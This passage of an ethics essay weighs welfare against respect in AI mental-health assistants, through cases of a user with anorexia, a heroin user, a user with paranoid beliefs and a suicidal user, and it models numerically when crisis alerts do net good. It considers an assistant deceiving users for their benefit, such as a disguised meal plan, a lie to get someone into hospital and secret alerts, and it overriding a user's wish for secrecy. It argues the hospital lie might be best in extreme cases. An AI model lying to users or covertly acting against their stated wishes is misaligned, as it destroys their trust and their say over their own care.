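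Deceiving her might help her more than honestly refusing. The assistant could give her a plan that it called a diet but that contained enough food for her to recover. If she followed it, she would be better off, so the deception comes close to meeting all four conditions. It probably doesn't meet them all, because many people with anorexia know a great deal about food. She would be likely to notice, and would then have reason to distrust all later advice. The assistant could instead openly offer to plan regular meals with her, or ask what she would like to be well enough to do. She may refuse and try another chatbot, but the deceptive plan has little chance of doing better if she is likely to notice it.

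For Owen, welfare and respect usually favor the same answer. Suppose he has just left a locked ward, writes that he is going to use heroin tonight whatever anyone says, and asks how to make it less dangerous. Refusing to tell him would put him at greater risk without stopping him. The assistant can warn him that his tolerance has fallen and that people who use alone have nobody to help them. It can tell him to keep naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, with someone who knows how to give it. It can also help him find a clinic that will start medication tomorrow.

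This is harm reduction, which aims to make a risky activity less dangerous for people who aren't going to stop. Kaveladze and colleagues list both it and respect for autonomy among the principles behind community helpers. Such advice might make heroin seem safe, so the assistant should say plainly that it isn't. If Owen asks to be told that one more time won't matter, the assistant can decline to say so, because it isn't true. A company may still prefer to say nothing because it fears blame, but silence would protect only the company.

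Nadia wants the assistant to confirm that her head teacher is having her watched. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethical framework for humanlike AI, recommends that AI put accuracy before agreement and acknowledge what someone experiences without elaborating on a belief that nobody can verify. The assistant could tell Nadia that this sounds frightening, that it finds no hidden threats in the emails she pasted, and that it can't know what happens at her school. It could then ask how she has been sleeping.

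Agreeing with a delusion can be dangerous. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues include a reported case of a woman whose schizophrenia had been under control. She relapsed after relying on an AI that told her the diagnosis was wrong, though one report can't prove that the AI caused the relapse.

A more tempting lie would be to tell Nadia that the hospital is the one place her head teacher can't reach her. It might get her into treatment tonight, but once she found out, she would have real evidence that people trick her into hospital. If she were in immediate danger and nothing honest had worked, the lie might still be best for her, and then the conflict would be real. An assistant could rarely know it was in that situation.

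### A suicidal user who forbids disclosure

Now suppose that Ruth is at home. She writes that she intends to end her life tonight and won't call anyone, and she forbids the assistant to tell anyone. She has never nominated a contact, but the company could find a way to reach her sister. Alerting her sister might save Ruth, but it would plainly override her choice. The conflict is real unless a more respectful response would help her as much.

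When a suicidal person refuses help, an obvious response is to ask why, but chatbots rarely do. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (September 2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots suggested help at first, but they differed widely in how long they continued. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In each of the five pairs of versions compared, the newer one stopped suggesting help sooner. After the first refusal, the chatbots urged the user to get help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was making it difficult in only 2% of them.

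Dropping a suggestion after one refusal isn't necessarily respectful, because the person may want someone to ask why. Repeating it ten times also shows little interest in their answer. If Ruth said she couldn't bear to worry her sister, the assistant could help her write a message asking only for company tonight. The scripted user never explained or softened a refusal, so the study can't show how often this would work. The study also understates how attentive some chatbots were in other ways. The Claude models seldom brought up outside help again, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply.

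Suggesting that someone contact a friend may work better than suggesting a service. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). Suggestions of professional or crisis support were not linked to such contact. The difference may be partly because chatbots suggest friends more often to people who mention having some.

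Someone who won't let an assistant tell anyone may still tell a clinician who asks. Psychiatric Times (2025) advises clinicians to ask patients whether they have told a chatbot things they haven't told their clinician or family. Most people in the survey were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so many of them have a clinician who could ask. But a clinician's question can't help Ruth tonight, and she may refuse everything else the assistant suggests.

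### How much good alerts would have to do

Whatever an alert would do for Ruth, a company has to choose a policy for all its users. The formula for how many people alerts can silence before they do more harm than good also shows, when rearranged, how effective alerts must be. If talking averts a share *c* of serious harms, alerts avert a further share *a* among people who still confide, and a share *d* of users stop confiding, alerts do good overall only if (*c* + *a*)(1 − *d*) is more than *c*, which means that

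*a* > *cd* / (1 − *d*).

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 users would otherwise come to serious harm, that talking saves 5% of them, and that alerts would make 30% stop confiding. Talking alone saves 50 people. With alerts, 300 users stop confiding, including 15 whom talking would have saved. To do better than talking alone, alerts must save more than 15 others among the 700 who still confide, so *a* must exceed about 2.1%. If only 10% stopped confiding, the threshold would be about 0.6%. If half did, it would be 5%, the same as the share saved by talking.

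In the model, the people who fall silent face the same risk as everyone else, but they may be in more danger. Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rank possible replies to a user who was thinking of suicide. Those with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that gave crisis resources or brought in a person. Those with two or more signs of high risk, such as a hospital stay or active suicidal thoughts, had almost no preference between these replies and ones that continued the conversation. If the people who fall silent are twice as likely to come to harm as everyone else, the required *a* doubles to about 4.3%. But the replies were hypothetical, so the rankings can't show how many people would stop confiding.

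Alerts can also do harm, for example by leading to a needless detention, so *a* in the model must be net of such harms. If alerts protected 3% of these users and harmed 1% equally badly, *a* would be 2%, just below the required 2.1%. The model also leaves out users whom a detector flags by mistake, who would lose their privacy for no benefit.

One objection is that a company shouldn't settle the matter by adding up benefits. Tech Policy Press' *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots* argues that benefits to many users don't justify the worst outcomes for a few who had no say in the design. This is a good reason to involve suicidal people in choosing the policy. It doesn't clearly favor having alerts or not having them, because alerts could discourage one person from talking and so lead to their death, while without alerts another could die alone.

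### The case against a remaining conflict and the case for one

Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who once hid suicidal thoughts from everyone close to her, gives a good argument against having ChatGPT alert other people about suicidal users in Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025). She predicts that if it does, "far fewer suicidal people will confide in it." She cites a study in which 48% of American adults who had considered suicide said they had already concealed it from a therapist or physician. She thinks confiding in a chatbot is better than being entirely alone with these thoughts, if it responds well and gives no dangerous advice.

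A woman whose husband had died by suicide commented on Freedenthal's post that ChatGPT had saved her life. She wrote that being able to say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police was essential to surviving. Another reader objected that Freedenthal's assumption isn't safe because chatbots do sometimes give dangerous advice. Freedenthal agreed that chatbots must first meet her conditions. If they do, and if her prediction is right, the same policy would serve suicidal users' welfare and respect their wish for secrecy.

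One could also argue that an assistant can't disrespect anyone, because only people can. The philosopher Edward Harcourt (2025) argues in *What should we do about chatbots?* that people should see chatbots as tools, not new members of the human community. If he is right, Ruth has no moral relationship with the assistant that an alert could betray. But she still has one with the people who run it. They decide what she is promised, who reads her messages and whom to tell, so they would face the conflict between welfare and respect.

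The argument that a conflict remains begins with Ruth having already confided, so alerting her sister tonight can't prevent that. If she has rejected every suggestion, seems about to act, and has a kind sister downstairs, an alert may well be her best chance. In *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots*, the researcher Edgcomb warns that AI may override patients when their capacity fluctuates. Edgcomb thinks the tension is strongest when AI predicts suicide and prompts interventions that the patient rejects.

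Human therapists face a similar problem, and their promise of confidentiality has limits. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) quotes law professor Ryan Calo, who says that confidentiality doesn't necessarily hold when harm is pending. Calo was discussing users who plan violence against others, and reporting them is easier to justify than reporting users who are suicidal. But in many places therapists may also break confidentiality to prevent a suicide, and most people would agree that a therapist who does so gives up something of value.

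So there is a real conflict in Ruth's case if honest persuasion has failed and an alert would probably help her. Some Kantians would still disagree. Cholbi might say the alert respects Ruth, because keeping her alive serves her own wish that her family be all right. Anyone who believes in a moral remainder will think the company still owes her an explanation, even if telling her sister was right. Such conflicts are probably rare, and an assistant that sees only a person's messages can't reliably tell when it faces one.

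A company could try to reduce the conflict by warning users, before they confide anything, that it may contact someone if their life seems to be in immediate danger. An alert would then no longer break a promise, though Ruth might still object to it. But the warning would also lead some people to keep quiet. If *a* were 2% in the illustrative example, announced alerts would avert 4.9% of harms, slightly less than with no alerts. Secret alerts would avert 7%, because nobody would know to keep quiet.

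Secret alerts would therefore be better for users' welfare but would deceive every user who confided in the assistant. They would also be hard to hide, since users would know when a relative had been called. If discovery led 60% of users to stop confiding in the assistant, it would avert only 2.8% of harms.
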